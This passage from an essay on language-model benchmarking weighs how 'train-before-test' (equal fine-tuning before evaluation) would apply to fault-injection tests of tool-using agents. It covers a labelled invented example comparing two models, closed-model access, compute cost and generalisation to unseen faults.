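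Zhang and colleagues use "inherent" to mean what a model can achieve after training for the test, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in fault-injection studies.

### Performance as shipped and potential after adaptation

Suppose that a tester injects time-outs into the tools of two models, then fine-tunes both on the same 5,000 recorded runs with time-outs and tests them again on new tasks:

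| Disturbed score (invented) | As shipped | After the same training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Model Y | 58 | 79 | 21 |

Model X leads by 12 points as shipped, perhaps because its developer had already trained it on time-outs. Model Y had less practice with time-outs but learns more from the new runs, so it leads by 5 points after training.

Both rankings are correct. A company that will use a model unchanged should choose X, while one that has similar recordings and can fine-tune the model should choose Y, provided it can do enough training. If each model's gain grew in proportion to the training, Y would overtake X about 70 per cent of the way through (12 / 17), so a company that could do only half the training should still choose X.

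Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, makes the same distinction. Ordinary leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while rankings after equal training show which adapts best to new data. The 2025 preprint of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* recommends making equal training a default part of benchmarking. Both versions of the paper say that this training should complement ordinary testing, which remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

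In a fault-injection study, the zero-shot score is the relevant one if the researchers want to know how a released model will cope with failures. If they want to claim that one developer's architecture or general training is a better basis for robust agents, their result could instead be explained by that developer's model having had more practice with failures. Giving every model the same training before the test would help rule this out.

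### Applying the design to tool-using agents

The most obvious obstacle is access to the models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, and argue that the providers are at fault. That does not help a tester who wants to compare current agents. A tester could fine-tune the models in the Princeton study, for example, only as far as their developers' services permit. Where a company does offer fine-tuning, it controls the method, so the same data may not prepare its model in the same way as a competitor's.

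Leaving out closed models would exclude many of the strongest agents. Comparing fine-tuned open models with closed models that had not received the same training would make preparation unequal again, as in Lewandowska's comparison of her fine-tuned ToolLLaMA with GPT-4 Turbo.

The training may also teach models to handle only the faults it contains. Suppose models X and Y also face damaged prices, which appeared nowhere in the 5,000 runs. After training, X improves from 60 to 62 and Y from 49 to 53. X still leads by 9 points, so Y's lead after training applies to time-outs and not to faults in general, which a study that tested only time-outs would miss.

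Testing on held-out disturbances would catch the problem, but it conflicts with the aim of equal preparation. Fine-tuning removed only a third of the gap on MMLU Pro, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the training data did not match the test closely enough. MMLU Pro questions have ten answer choices, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four choices, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

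If a modest change in format matters this much, training the models on time-outs may do little to even out differences in their earlier practice with damaged data. Training them on damaged data would work better, but damaged data would then no longer be a held-out disturbance.

A possible compromise is to train every model on the same successful runs, in the test's own call format and harness, and inject faults only during the test. This could reduce differences in familiarity with the setup without teaching any response to the faults. Such differences can be large, as Xu and colleagues found when they trained a small Qwen model in Codex. The models could still differ in how much practice with faults they had before release.

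Equal training can also make a test so easy that all the models score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. This happened with tool choice when Zhang and Zhu fine-tuned four Qwen models. Injecting faults might separate such models again, but a tester would have to check that the scores with faults were not also near the maximum.

The training would probably also take more computing time for agents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of H100 processor time to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them, even though they limited each training text to 600 tokens. An agent's record is usually much longer, and in MCPVerse the tool definitions alone can take tens of thousands of tokens.

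Someone also has to produce the training runs. Zhang and colleagues note that many benchmarks no longer include training data and recommend that new ones provide it. For agents, another model might write the solutions, as ChatGPT did for ToolLLaMA. This could bring back some of the inequality, because the chosen model's way of calling tools may be more familiar to some tested models than to others.
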